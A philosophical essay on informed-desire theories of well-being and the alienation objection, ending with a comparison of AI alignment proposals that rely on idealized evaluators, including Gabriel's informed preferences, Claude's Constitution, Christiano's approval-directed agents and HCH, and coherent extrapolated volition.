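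The obtuse life has real attractions, such as evenings that other people's troubles can't spoil. Enjoying them fully requires not noticing those troubles, while the attractions of the sympathetic life depend on noticing them. Rosati concludes that an advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one of them.

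In the amnesia model, for example, someone has to recover the memories, and her own character may affect how she judges them. A sympathetic person may see the obtuse life as a long series of small cruelties, while an obtuse person may remember the sympathetic life as a lot of fuss. A theorist could make her neutral by removing both traits, but it is unclear what would then move her to recommend either life.

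Shemmer's summary requires the advisor to occupy both points of view at once, which seems too demanding. People can't take in two symphonies at once, but they can compare them because they bring roughly the same taste to both concerts. Rosati is better understood as asking what could serve as that constant taste when someone compares whole characters.

One option is to give the advisor only the concerns that the two characters share, which might include loving music, disliking pain and wanting company. She could use these to compare the lives, and sometimes they would be enough to decide between them. But they leave out sympathy, which is the main difference between the lives. If the obtuse life contained less pain and just as much music, she would recommend it without considering whether other people's feelings matter to the person she is advising. A theorist could instead ask her only which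 life felt more pleasant. Her answer may well not depend on her character, but a full-information account is about what people would want, and people want many things besides pleasant feelings.

Norlin objects that Rosati does not demonstrate that an ideal advisor is impossible and can only insist that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. This seems fair, because her premise is about what *normal* people need to appreciate a life, and the advisor is not supposed to be normal. Good novelists can portray both a kind character and a callous one from the inside, then go back to preferring kindness. Perhaps an ideal advisor does the same much better. We don't know how far this ability extends, or whether a novelist who *fully* grasped the appeal of callousness would still return to preferring kindness.

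Norlin's complaint therefore shows that Rosati has not refuted full-information accounts, but it doesn't show that a suitable advisor is possible. Anyone who defines a person's good by an ideal advisor's wishes needs some reason to think such an advisor could exist. The problem arises even for familiar choices, such as Rosati's example of choosing between the arts and business, so theorists can't dismiss it as limited to exotic cases.

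### The same facts, put differently

An advisor with a stable character would still have to take in the facts in some particular form. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor who has a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to work out whether he would want the job after cognitive psychotherapy, which involves attending to the facts vividly and repeatedly. Velleman objects that the same fact can be represented in many ways, and that different representations can move the same person differently.

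Suppose one of the relevant facts is that the professor would commute by car for ninety minutes on each of 225 working days a year. He could represent this as an hour and a half a day, which sounds bearable, or as two weeks of every year, day and night, in a car. He could also picture the brake lights ahead of him on a wet Tuesday. All three representations are accurate. If the first leaves him wanting the job and the second puts him off, there is no single answer to what he would want if he represented the facts vividly.

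Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't settle which representation to use, because several can be equally vivid. Requiring the most vivid one wouldn't help, because film of a single car crash is more vivid than a table of accident rates but a worse guide to the risk. The professor might go through every accurate representation, but he would have to take them in some order and spend more time on some than on others.

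Velleman raises a related problem. No human can know everything, so making someone fully informed would require substantially changing their psychology. Memory, attention and emotional range could each be expanded in more than one way, and the resulting minds might want different things. A theorist who picks one set of changes must justify the choice, and can't do so by saying that it gives the right answer about what is good for the person, because the account is supposed to determine that answer.

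### Advisors from different times

People's concerns also change over their lives. Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that each person has a different idealized self for each time at which a theorist might idealize them. Ruth at twenty wants adventure, and Ruth at seventy wants to be near her grandchildren. If both become fully informed, they may still disagree about how she should have spent her thirties.

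Crazy88 considers three responses. Privileging the self at one particular time seems ad hoc. Choosing the self at the end of life, who has the most experience, faces the problem that Ruth could become many different seventy-year-olds depending on what she does now. Another response is to claim that all the idealized selves would agree, which seems unlikely and needs a substantial defence.

The remaining response is to combine the selves' views, as crazy88 proposes with a parliament of selves. But any such method has to settle how much weight each self gets. Crazy88 compares this to the problem of comparing different people's well-being, where we can assign numbers to each person's preferences but have no common scale. Suppose that the young advisor gives touring with a band 90 points and law school 40, while the old advisor gives them 5 and 10. The band wins by 95 to 50. But if the old advisor's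 scale is just as meaningful when we multiply all her scores by twenty, law school wins by 240 to 190, even though neither advisor's preferences have changed.

Sometimes a choice determines which preferences a person will have. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her best-known example is having a first child. Before the birth, people can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and afterwards they may judge parenthood by preferences that it gave them. An ideal advisor would know what parenthood is like, but she would still have to choose between the preferences of the parent and those of the person who never had children.

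Parents who come to prefer parenthood end up endorsing their choice, but Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would endorse neither option. This person knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Bykvist says the difficulty is finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable.

Sidgwick tried to avoid this problem by asking what a person would *now* desire, before any of the possible lives had reshaped them. This works if people can imagine a future accurately without being changed by it. If Sobel and Rosati are right, people can't do this when the futures are very different.

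### No verdict, several verdicts or a verdict that depends on the order

If a fully informed advisor is strictly impossible, a definition based on her wishes fails. Railton's formula concerns what this advisor, A+, would want. On the standard treatment of counterfactual conditionals, developed by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, any claim about what would happen under an impossible condition is trivially true. It would then be true both that Ruth's advisor would want her to enter the convent and that she would want her not to. The definition would count anything as good for Ruth, even drinking bleach. A theorist could avoid this by requiring the advisor to be possible, but then the definition would imply that nothing is good for anyone.

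A theorist can use an impossible advisor the way scientists use perfectly frictionless surfaces, which also cannot exist, only if a person's verdicts converge as she gains information. As a surface gets smoother, the behaviour of a sliding block approaches a definite limit. If Ruth's preference kept swinging between the convent and the hotel as she learned more about each, there would be no limit for the advisor to represent. Treating idealization as a method of estimation, as crazy88 does, doesn't remove this difficulty, because if no ideal verdict exists, something else has to count as the right answer.

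Norlin's complaint suggests a less drastic conclusion: informed advisors are possible, but there are many of them. Velleman's alternative representations and Sobel's different times would both produce such advisors. When the advisors disagree, a definition that refers to "the" informed verdict refers to nothing. The theorist could say that one option is better for a person only if every advisor prefers it. Presumably all of Ruth's advisors would rather she drank water than bleach, so much ordinary advice would survive. But they might disagree about the convent, and then the definition would rank neither life above the other.

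Some people may welcome that result, since it is not obvious that one of Ruth's two lives must be better for her. But Shemmer holds that an acceptable reading of Railton's formula must give a determinate verdict, and requiring unanimity may leave the account without one on the choices people most want advice about.

A theorist can also specify the idealization procedure so precisely that it produces exactly one advisor with one verdict, but that verdict may then depend on the order of learning. Experiencing the convent or the hotel changes what Ruth believes and cares about, so she may end up with different views depending on which she experiences first. After the convent, the hotel might strike her as noisy and pointless, while after the hotel, the convent might strike her as lonely. The two resulting advisors have both experienced both lives, yet each recommends the one she experienced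 first. With ten lives, there are more than three and a half million possible orders.

The amnesia model keeps the order of the lives from affecting the advisor while she is living them, but the order may matter again when her memories return. If they return one at a time, the early ones can affect her reaction to the rest. If they all return together, her reaction may depend on which ones catch her attention.

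Sobel's ice cream test suggests varying the order of the experiences and looking for a consistent result. This works for ice cream because the taster's palate stays much the same, so the effects of order tend to cancel out. But experiencing a life can change a person's tastes. If half the orders produce a Ruth who loves the convent and half produce one who loves the hotel, averaging them gives a tie, even though none of these advisors thinks the two lives are equally good.

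Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. After converting, this self thinks the actual person should convert too, though that would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. If the order of learning brought about the conversion, another informed self could know all the same facts and remain secular. The facts alone would not explain why one informed self recommends entering a convent and the other doesn't.

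Crazy88 distinguishes idealized selves from extrapolated selves. An idealized self has certain characteristics, such as unlimited knowledge, however it came to have them. An extrapolated self is what a person would become by going through particular changes, so a description of it has to include the path. A definition that mentions only the characteristics may fit both the Ruth who loves the convent and the Ruth who loves the hotel. Specifying the path picks out one of them, but whoever chose the path has then helped decide what counts as good for Ruth, and could have reached the opposite verdict by showing her the hotel first.

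## How do defenders of informed-desire theories reply?

Before defenders can answer Rosati, they have to explain why they idealize desires at all. David Enoch pressed this question in *Why Idealize?* (2005), using an example that Sobel quotes in his reply. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to charge your watch's battery and clean its mechanism. The time doesn't depend on what your watch shows, so a better watch brings you closer to the truth. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a watch with a failing battery would still be right, and you would have no such reason to fix it.

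According to most informed-desire theories, a person's desires make things good for them rather than detecting a goodness that was already there. It is therefore unclear why those desires would need improving. Enoch suspects that theorists improve them because unimproved desires give embarrassing answers, such as that drinking bleach is good for someone who wants to drink what is in a glass and doesn't know it is bleach. He thinks this is ad hoc, because the theorist is adjusting the theory to match answers that came from outside it.

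Enoch looks for better reasons and accepts only one. David Lewis pointed out that people often try to imagine an option fully before they trust their desire for it. Enoch replies that this habit makes most sense if people believe, perhaps wrongly, that value is something to be discovered. He makes an exception for theorists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value. Sobel observes that many of the best-known defenders, including Railton and Brandt, proposed such revisions. But the exception does little to help them with alienation, since a revised concept of a person's good still has to be a concept of *that person's* good.

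Enoch's challenge makes this worry more pressing. Railton thinks that someone's good must engage them, and Enoch takes this thought to be about "me as I actually am, not my ideal advisor". If Enoch is right, Railton's reason for appealing to people's desires supports appealing to their actual desires, and idealization weakens the connection that made the theory attractive. Rosati's example of a blunt person, whose informed self gains an empathy that she lacks, would then illustrate a problem that was there from the start.

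### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel agrees with Enoch that idealizing makes sense only if there are independent facts to get right. But he thinks these are facts about the options and not about their value. How pineapple tastes to someone, or what living in Los Angeles would be like for them, doesn't depend on what they want. A theorist can therefore give people information to improve their grasp of the options, then let their desires determine what is good for them.

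Sobel wants desires to respond to what an option is really like. Someone who wants to drink bleach wants it only as they falsely imagine it. Sobel thinks people mean this when they say they didn't "really" want something they once pursued. If getting what you want is good for you, a theorist has to distinguish wanting a thing from wanting what you mistook it for. The requirement that desires be informed then comes from the desire theory itself.

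Sobel responds to the suspicion that theorists choose the idealization to get the answers they like. He points to a common complaint against them, that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want. Anyone trying to fix the results would have picked a more predictable idealization. This is a fair point about careers and marriages, but everyone can predict that a fully informed person would not want to drink bleach.

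Sobel answers the alienation worry with the example of butter pecan ice cream. Suppose you have never tried it and don't want any, but would like it if you did. The ice cream already suits you, and you would hardly feel alienated from it because you hadn't known you would like it. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to the child's own tastes. Similarly, travellers ask local people where to eat, and it would be very odd to refuse to ask because the desires you would form on hearing the answer seemed threateningly alien.

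He adds that Enoch's alternative is no less alienating. Enoch thinks the default for a desire theory is to count every actual desire, including uninformed ones and ones the person disowns. A smoker, for example, may hate her craving for cigarettes. A theory that gives this craving the same authority as her other desires hardly seems to connect her good more closely with her than an informed-desire theory does.

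### When information changes what suits someone

Sobel thinks the connection to the actual person is secure as long as an accurate understanding of the options would engage the desires and concerns that person *already* has. One way to check this is to imagine giving someone the thing without the information. If you hand a cone of butter pecan ice cream to someone who knows nothing about it, she enjoys it. She already had the taste for it, and with the information she would only have known that in advance.

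Griffin's caviar fails this check. Shemmer gives the similar case of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving difficult theorems. If we hand the labourer a theorem, he will probably be baffled. In both cases, Railton's advisor can recommend something else.

The blunt person also fails the check, because keeping quiet without empathy would bring her nothing she values. Her advisor still recommends that she keep quiet.

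Sobel could reply that the blunt person would care about her friends' discomfort if she felt it, just as you would like butter pecan if you tasted it. Both claims may be true, but you would taste the ice cream with the palate you have, whereas she would need a new emotional capacity, which is what would make her care. If any change that would make a person care about something were enough, hypnosis would be too. Sobel can exclude hypnosis because it teaches nobody anything about the options, but this reason doesn't exclude empathy if Rosati is right that the blunt person needs it to grasp what her remarks are like for her friends.

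This creates a problem for Sobel's defence. He idealizes to give a person the most accurate understanding of her options, but his assurance that the results won't be alien to her depends on her keeping her existing concerns. In choices about ice cream and restaurants, a theorist can satisfy both demands. When accurate understanding changes what a person cares about, the theorist has to give up some accuracy or accept advice from someone with different concerns.

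Sobel says only that people are *typically* not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. This is enough to answer Enoch, who is supposed to have shown that only actual desires can avoid alienation, but not Rosati, whose argument needs only some exceptions. Sobel also acknowledges that idealization loses its best rationale to the extent that it can't give people an accurate forecast of their options. He lists his own earlier argument about first kisses among the serious criticisms he hasn't dealt with.

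Shemmer explores keeping the fully informed advisor but limiting what the advisor may ask for. The advisor must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to somebody the actual person has good reason to trust. Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would be simpler but circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which is what the theory is supposed to explain. Shemmer's limit rules out advice from an informed self who has undergone an optional religious conversion and wants the actual person to convert too. Its effect on the blunt person is less clear, since she may have good reason to trust a kind friend who would see the point of the advice immediately. Shemmer concludes that the most defensible reading of Railton's formula still doesn't match what people ordinarily think of as well-being.

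### Returning to actual desires

Others avoid appealing to a changed advisor by basing a person's good on the person's actual desires. It is then hard to explain why people can benefit from things they have never thought of wanting.

Donald Hubin's *Hypothetical Motivation* (1996), as Sobel describes it, relies on actual intrinsic desires, meaning desires for things for their own sake. On this view, someone who is disappointed on getting what she thought she wanted has learned that she never intrinsically desired it. Her disappointment is evidence of this but doesn't make it true. Information still helps people satisfy their intrinsic desires, for example by revealing that a glass contains petrol and not gin, but no hypothetical person's wishes have any authority.

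This causes little trouble in most cases of ignorance. A person who has never tasted pineapple presumably wants to enjoy her food, and pineapple would satisfy that desire. The view has more trouble explaining a benefit that serves nothing a person already wants for its own sake. A man who has never cared about music might come to love it, but if he has no broader desire that music would satisfy, Hubin's approach gives us no reason to call it good for him now. Enoch also thinks that counting only intrinsic desires needs a justification just as much as idealization does.

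In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy (1999) rejects what he describes as a consensus among desire theorists that only hypothetical desires determine what is good for a person. Noggle credits him with developing the idea that something can be good for a person because it satisfies a general desire, even if the person has no specific desire for it. For example, lonely Dave has no desire for a cat, but he wants companionship, which a cat would provide. We can conclude that a cat would be good for him without asking what a better-informed Dave would want.

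Noggle doubts that this avoids hypothetical desires. A person who doesn't know that the morning star is Venus can want to see Venus without wanting to see the morning star, and will be annoyed if someone wakes her at dawn to look at it. Similarly, Dave can want companionship without wanting a cat. Noggle argues that if the theorist counts anything that amounts to what a person wants, even if the person wouldn't recognize it, exotic cases will count too. Opera would satisfy a wish for good music in someone who had the right musical education. A man who wants a minor political career could have one if he converted to extreme racism and rose through the Ku Klux Klan. It would be absurd to say that doing so would improve the life of everyone with modest political ambitions.

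The point about Venus seems weaker than the examples that follow it. If you want a sandwich, the sandwich in front of you will satisfy your desire, even if you have never wanted that sandwich in particular. Similarly, Dave's wish for company is an actual desire that a cat would satisfy. The racist career is more troubling because the man must become someone else to have it. Murphy's side could answer that the career would frustrate many other desires the man has now, such as his desire to treat people decently. But the conversion would remove those desires, so Murphy's side must explain why they still count afterwards.

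Eden Lin's *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize* (2019) offers another way to do without a fully informed advisor. On his view, Same World Subjectivism, whether something is good for you in a situation depends on your attitude to it in that same situation. You may have no interest in pineapple today, but if you like it when you eat it, it is good for you in that situation. If the blunt person stays quiet but never comes to like it, her silence does her no good.

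Lin's view handles the pineapple and cat cases, but it has trouble when people remain ignorant after they get the thing. Suppose a woman inherits a small painting, doesn't realize that her beloved grandmother painted it, and leaves it in the attic. An informed-desire theorist can say that having the painting is good for her because she would treasure it if she knew. On Lin's view, it is hard to see how the painting benefits her while she is indifferent to it. Lin's view also implies that if Ruth would love the convent once she had joined it, her later love counts in its favour, however little the life attracts her now.

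### Keeping the central desires fixed

Noggle proposes allowing some idealization while protecting the desires that make someone the person they are. He pictures a mind as a web, with a few very general desires and convictions at the centre supporting many specific ones at the edge. Some central desires, such as those for food, love and self-esteem, are probably common to everyone. Others are personal, such as a commitment to honesty or to raising a family. He says a change preserves a person's integrity if it leaves this centre in place.

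Noggle can imagine events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk, and others that would turn him into a neo-Nazi. Either man might be the same human being as Noggle, but Noggle wouldn't identify with either of them or treat their wishes as a guide to his own good. Correcting his belief about which bus goes to the library, however, helps him get what he cares about. So a theorist should correct a person's peripheral desires and beliefs and let the central ones set the standard.

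This lets Noggle explain why anyone should idealize. The purpose of correcting Dave's ignorance about cats is to bring his specific desires into line with his deeper wish for company. The explanation also limits how far to idealize, because replacing the deeper wish would defeat that purpose.

A problem arises when a person's central commitments rest on ignorance. A man might organize his life around a preacher whose miracles are fraudulent. If the theorist leaves his faith in the preacher intact, giving the preacher his savings may count as good for him, but correcting that faith may also remove much of what he lives for. Noggle might reply that the man's central desire is more general, perhaps to serve God, and that the preacher is only a mistaken means. This reply works if the man would agree, but for some followers loyalty to the preacher is the central commitment.

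Noggle accepts that the line between centre and edge is blurred, and that people sometimes ask questions that go beyond it. He says that asking what would make a life go well is like asking for a good move in chess, while asking what kind of person to be is like asking whether to play chess or draughts. On this view, the blunt person's advisor may be right that it would be better to be kind, but that is advice about which person to become. It doesn't show that keeping quiet is good for the person she is.

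His chess comparison works less well for people whose central commitments conflict. Noggle discusses Rosati's example of a devoted follower of Ayn Rand who organizes his life around the virtue of selfishness but also longs for friends, though others find him rude and dogmatic. Noggle suggests that if both concerns are central, the man can ask which fits better with the rest of what he cares about. Resolving the conflict this way would change part of who he is, but he would judge the change by concerns he already has.

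### Must a good be able to engage the person?

Defenders of full information can also question the alienation constraint. If something can be good for the blunt person even though she could never care about it, the opening premise of Rosati's first argument is false. In *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (2009), Sarch attacks five arguments that Rosati gave for the constraint in her 1996 article.

One argument for the constraint, from Rosati, is that it would explain why people who sincerely judge something to be good for them normally feel some motivation to pursue it. Sarch replies that people often misjudge their own good and are motivated anyway. The constraint limits what really is good for people, so it can't explain why their mistaken judgements motivate them.

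Another argument is that value exists only because there are creatures to whom things matter, so being good for someone must have to do with motivation. Sarch answers that there would be no salami without creatures who make sausages, but nobody concludes that being salami has to do with motivation.

Rosati also argues that if someone could not care about a thing, you could never justify to her the claim that it is good for her. Sarch thinks "justify" is ambiguous here. You might be unable to *convince* her, but people can fail to be convinced of true claims. If Rosati means that there could be no *evidence* for the claim, she is assuming what she needs to prove.

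The fourth argument is that people ought, other things being equal, to care about their own good, and that they can't be obliged to do what they are unable to do. Sarch imagines Jack, who promises his Wagner-loving girlfriend that he will care more about opera, although he can't. Sarch thinks Jack is still obliged, other things being equal, to keep the promise. Some people will doubt that a promise to do the impossible binds anyone, so this reply is less secure than the one about salami.

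The last argument, which Sarch finds the most promising, is that a creature's good must suit its nature, and people are by nature self-governing, so their good must be something they could choose to pursue. He offers the counterexample of Mark, who is fascinated with torturing small animals. Only massive brain surgery would stop Mark, yet Sarch thinks he would be much better off without the fascination.

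This example is hard to assess because Mark's habit also gets him into trouble with his neighbours. If he dislikes the trouble, he has a reason of his own to want to lose the fascination, and Rosati can accept that losing it would be useful to him. To make the case decisive, we have to imagine that nobody ever finds out and that Mark has no regrets. Many people would still say that he lives badly, but the two sides disagree about whether his life would go better *for him* without the cruelty.

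Sarch also argues that no theory of well-being could satisfy Rosati's two-tier version of the constraint. He borrows Fred Feldman's character Stoicus, who calmly decides that he never wants to feel sensory pleasure again and wouldn't change his mind however much he learned. Hedonists, who hold that pleasure is what makes life go well, must say that pleasure is still good for him, so their theory violates the constraint. Sarch then adds Stoicus Jr., who doesn't want any of his desires satisfied. Desire theories, which hold that the satisfaction of people's desires is what is good for them, therefore violate the constraint too.

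Desire theorists could reply that what is good for Stoicus Jr. is whatever he wants, such as time to meditate, and not the additional fact that he got it. Sarch rejects this because he thinks a thing's intrinsic value must depend only on its intrinsic features, and whether someone wants an apple is not an intrinsic feature of the apple. But a desire theorist may well deny that this principle applies to being good *for* someone, which looks like a relation between a thing and a person. Sarch's replies to Rosati's arguments are therefore more persuasive than his attempt to refute her conclusion.

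The constraint has other opponents. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) reports that Richard Arneson directly contested Railton's view in 1999. It also cites a 2017 argument by Lin that a good can benefit someone who is incapable of having a favourable attitude towards it. Many things seem to be good for a newborn baby, for example, even though it may be too young to have attitudes towards most of them.

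Accepting this kind of help creates a serious problem for informed-desire theorists, because it means giving up the constraint that was Railton's own reason for basing a person's good on desires. A theorist who says that silence is good for the blunt person whether or not she could ever care about it needs some other reason to involve her desires at all. Sarch doesn't face this problem, because he isn't defending a pure desire theory. He thinks a person's well-being depends on happiness together with success in projects that are actually worthwhile.

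Dale Dorsey defended the constraint in 2017 on different grounds. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, he thinks the nature of valuing supports it. We might develop this idea as follows. To call something good for a person is to say that it is worth valuing from her position. If she could not value it from there, however clearly she understood it, then calling it good for her seems to describe someone else's values. This argument doesn't depend on whether her judgements motivate her or on what anyone could prove to her, so Sarch's replies to arguments that do depend on those things don't answer it.

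Babies are a problem for this defence, since they may not value anything. Dorsey's side could restrict the constraint to people who can value things. The theory would then need a separate account of what is good for babies, but the restriction would make no difference to the blunt person, who values many things, including her own frankness.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar show that philosophers still disagree about what the constraint means. Some understand alienation as a lack of *feeling* for a good, and others as a poor *fit* between the good and a person's values and aims. The difference matters for their claim that an AI system with no feelings could in principle be a person in John Rawls's political sense, which requires, among other things, the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. If alienation is a lack of feeling, such a system would be alienated from anything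 it called its good, but it might still pursue something that fits its aims.

This distinction also helps with human cases. A grieving man may feel nothing at the thought of seeing his children, even though seeing them fits the aims he has lived by. Staying silent would neither appeal to the blunt person nor fit her aims, so her advisor's recommendation seems alien on either reading.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar go further and suggest that the worry about alienation is really about *authority*. People object to philosophers who claim to know other people's good better than those people do. On this reading, the constraint can't protect every opinion people have about their own good. If it did, Lonnie's doctor would be overstepping by recommending clear liquids. A full-information theorist can add that nobody is overruling the blunt person, since the advisor is a version of her. But the theorist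 has decided which version speaks for her, and she may not recognize its authority.

### What each position implies when cares conflict

The positions mostly agree about Dave, whose actual concerns are similar to those he would have if he were informed. They disagree about the blunt person, assuming as before that she lacks empathy rather than information.

| Position | Is a cat good for Dave? | Is keeping quiet good for the blunt person? |
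|---|---|---|
| Informed desires (Sobel) | Yes, because he would want one if he knew what it would be like | Yes, if understanding her options fully requires empathy |
| Actual desires (Hubin, Murphy) | Yes, because it would give him the company he already wants | No, unless it serves something else she wants |
| Attitudes in the situation itself (Lin) | Yes, if he would like having it | No, unless she would come to favour it while doing it |
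| Central desires fixed (Noggle) | Yes, because it serves a deeper wish | Only if it serves her central concerns as they are |
| No alienation constraint (Arneson, Sarch) | Depends on what else makes a life go well | Possibly, even if she could never care about it |

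## Which proposals for aligning AI rely on an idealized evaluator?

Sobel and Noggle disagree about how far a theorist may change someone before asking what is good for them. Anyone who designs an idealized evaluator for AI faces the same choice. Some designers would give an ordinary user a few more facts, while others would consult minds very unlike any that have existed. We can compare their proposals by asking four questions. Whose judgement should the AI follow? Does the designer give that person more information, more time, greater rationality or a better character? What does the person judge? And does the verdict define good behaviour or only estimate it?

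In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) offers a rough scale for how much a designer has changed someone. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was.

He calls the gap between a person's decision and their volition "distance". It depends largely on how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. At a short distance the person would readily agree once it was explained, as Fred would. At a medium distance they would need extended education and argument, though the answer would seem obvious afterwards. At a long distance they would find their volition "blankly incomprehensible".

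This scale leaves out whether a proposal gives the evaluator only information or changes what the evaluator cares about. We also need to ask this because it matters to the alienation objection. The blunt person understands the advice to keep quiet, but rejects it because she doesn't care how her friends feel. If only new feelings would change her mind, education and argument won't.

### The same person, better briefed

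Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things an AI system could follow: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, objective interests and moral values. Only informed preferences depend on what an improved version of the person would want. An AI that follows them "does what I would want it to do if I were rational and informed". The evaluator is the user with added information and instrumental rationality. This evaluator judges the AI's conduct, and the verdict defines what the AI should do.

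Gabriel turns to this option because people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. Some choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects. Others want very little because they have had so few opportunities that they wrongly believe they are entitled to nothing more. Correcting that belief alone might lead them to want more.

But Gabriel does not recommend informed preferences. He follows David Hume in thinking that someone could have full information, reason flawlessly about means and still have any goal, including harming themselves or others. His worry is almost the reverse of Rosati's, because he expects a malicious user to stay malicious after learning everything, whereas Rosati thinks learning everything would give the blunt person new concerns. They may have different kinds of information in mind, since Rosati's includes feeling what other people feel.

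How much idealization Gabriel's option involves depends on what "informed" means. The evaluator is still recognizably Lonnie if it means that a doctor has told him he is dehydrated, but is one of the most idealized in this debate if it means knowing everything that Railton's A+ knows.

"Rational" could also mean more than Gabriel intends. Some philosophers think that reason rules out worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass at the expense of health and relationships. An evaluator who was rational in this sense would have different ends from the grass-counter, and the designer would have to decide which ends reason requires. Gabriel sets this version aside because philosophers disagree so much about which ends those are. He prefers to look for fair principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. People would use this reflection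 to judge principles for everyone, not to decide what an assistant should do for one user.

### What AI developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. To be helpful, Claude should interpret a person's request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and also consider their final goals. If a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug and Claude notices others, it should point them out, because the programmer probably wants the whole program to work. It should also respect standards that the programmer might never think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

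This involves hardly any idealization, because the programmer already wants working code and would presumably be glad to hear about the other bugs. Claude has to interpret the programmer carefully but doesn't have to imagine a wiser version of them.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing, "and not just their immediate interests". They don't define flourishing there by what an informed user would approve of, so this is closer to Gabriel's objective interests. They balance it with respect for autonomy. If a user wants to fix a bug in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to do it the user's way, even though a better-informed version of the user might have sided with Claude. Yudkowsky recommends the same restraint between friends. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should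 stand.

The constitution appeals to an idealized person elsewhere, where Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to undermine human oversight of AI, partly because they believe a good person in Claude's position would respect it. This good person has a better character than most people, but isn't a version of the user and doesn't rate answers on the user's behalf. In the terms used earlier for informed selves, the good person is an example for Claude rather than an advisor to the user.

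OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes it as covering how OpenAI's models should handle conflicting instructions and risky situations, and as setting defaults for matters like honesty. OpenAI argues against training models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, since this would leave it "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Even if the standard were instead what each user would want if better informed, the company would still have to decide what counts as better informed.

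A developer could go further than careful interpretation and tell a model to do what the user would endorse on reflection. This instruction doesn't specify how long the reflection lasts or what happens during it, and the amount of idealization depends on both. After a minute, a student who asks for a finished essay might realize that she would rather learn to write it herself, a goal she already had but had lost sight of. After ten years, she might no longer care about essays, or about the degree she needed them for.

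### More time and more copies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made time the main addition in his proposal for approval-directed agents, which he published in 2014. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes the idea as one foundation of his work in the 2010s. (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, was the set of methods he hoped to use to build such systems.) An approval-directed system works for a human overseer, whom Christiano calls Hugh. It chooses what to do as follows:

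1. It lists the actions open to it.
2. For each action, it predicts the rating that Hugh would give after considering it at length.
3. It takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

Hugh doesn't have to think all this through, since the system only needs to predict what he would conclude. The system might be honest even without a rule against lying, because supervisors don't want their AI to lie to them.

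Christiano had Hugh rate actions because rating outcomes could require him to evaluate the entire future of the universe, which would take an extraordinarily capable judge. But the system can't do better than Hugh's understanding allows. For example, if Hugh couldn't see why a winning queen sacrifice in chess works, even after long thought, he would rate it poorly and the system wouldn't play it.

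Hugh's rating determines what the system does, but Christiano also wants Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that he expects to have better consequences. Hugh is therefore estimating something that doesn't depend on his approval, and he can be wrong about it. The alienation objection applies differently to an evaluator who estimates what is good than to one whose approval defines it.

Christiano recognized that a long period of thought might change Hugh's priorities, for example by making him care less about the real world or convincing him that he was living in a simulation. Christiano was more comfortable asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions, which would give his beliefs and values little time to drift. A similarly modest approach is hindsight feedback, in which people rate an answer after learning how it turned out.

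As AI systems became more capable, Christiano expected designers to strengthen the overseer gradually, with the existing overseer approving each improvement. Each change might be small, but the final overseer could be very different from the Hugh who approved the first change.

In 2016 Christiano described a way to improve Hugh's judgement without making him think for longer. Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question he asks it exactly as he would if he had such a machine. In effect, Hugh can consult copies of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

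Suppose Hugh must judge whether a bridge design is safe. He asks one copy of himself about the weight of the traffic, another about the riverbed and others about the steel. If Hugh and each copy ask ten questions, and the chain stops after five levels, more than 111,000 copies contribute to the answer, though none needs to do more than an afternoon's work. Christiano considered this his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he saw plenty of problems with it. He hoped AI systems could approximate it by predicting what people would say.

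This arrangement doesn't improve Hugh's character, so every copy shares any carelessness or cruelty he has. Christiano therefore hoped for good results only when the original person was suitably prudent and wise. He also thought that if Hugh is cautious about how he uses the answers he receives, the result is more likely to reflect his own judgement, but the arrangement can accomplish less.

### What the clauses of CEV add

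Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies idealization to humanity as a whole. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explain its appeal by imagining a genie that will enforce any moral theory we give it, literally and forever. A genie told to maximize pleasure might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat one pleasant experience. Every theory Muehlhauser and Helm consider seems to go wrong in a similar way, so they suggest extrapolating people's values instead of writing down a theory. They place CEV in the same family as Brandt's and Railton's accounts.

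The clauses of Yudkowsky's formula change people in different ways, and "knew more" alone can change someone slightly or a great deal. In the case of Fred and the diamond, it only corrects a belief. But Yudkowsky also imagines asking a hunter-gatherer Fred, who has never heard of computers, how to program a benevolent AI. This Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize the person who emerged, and expects that different possible Freds would write different programs.

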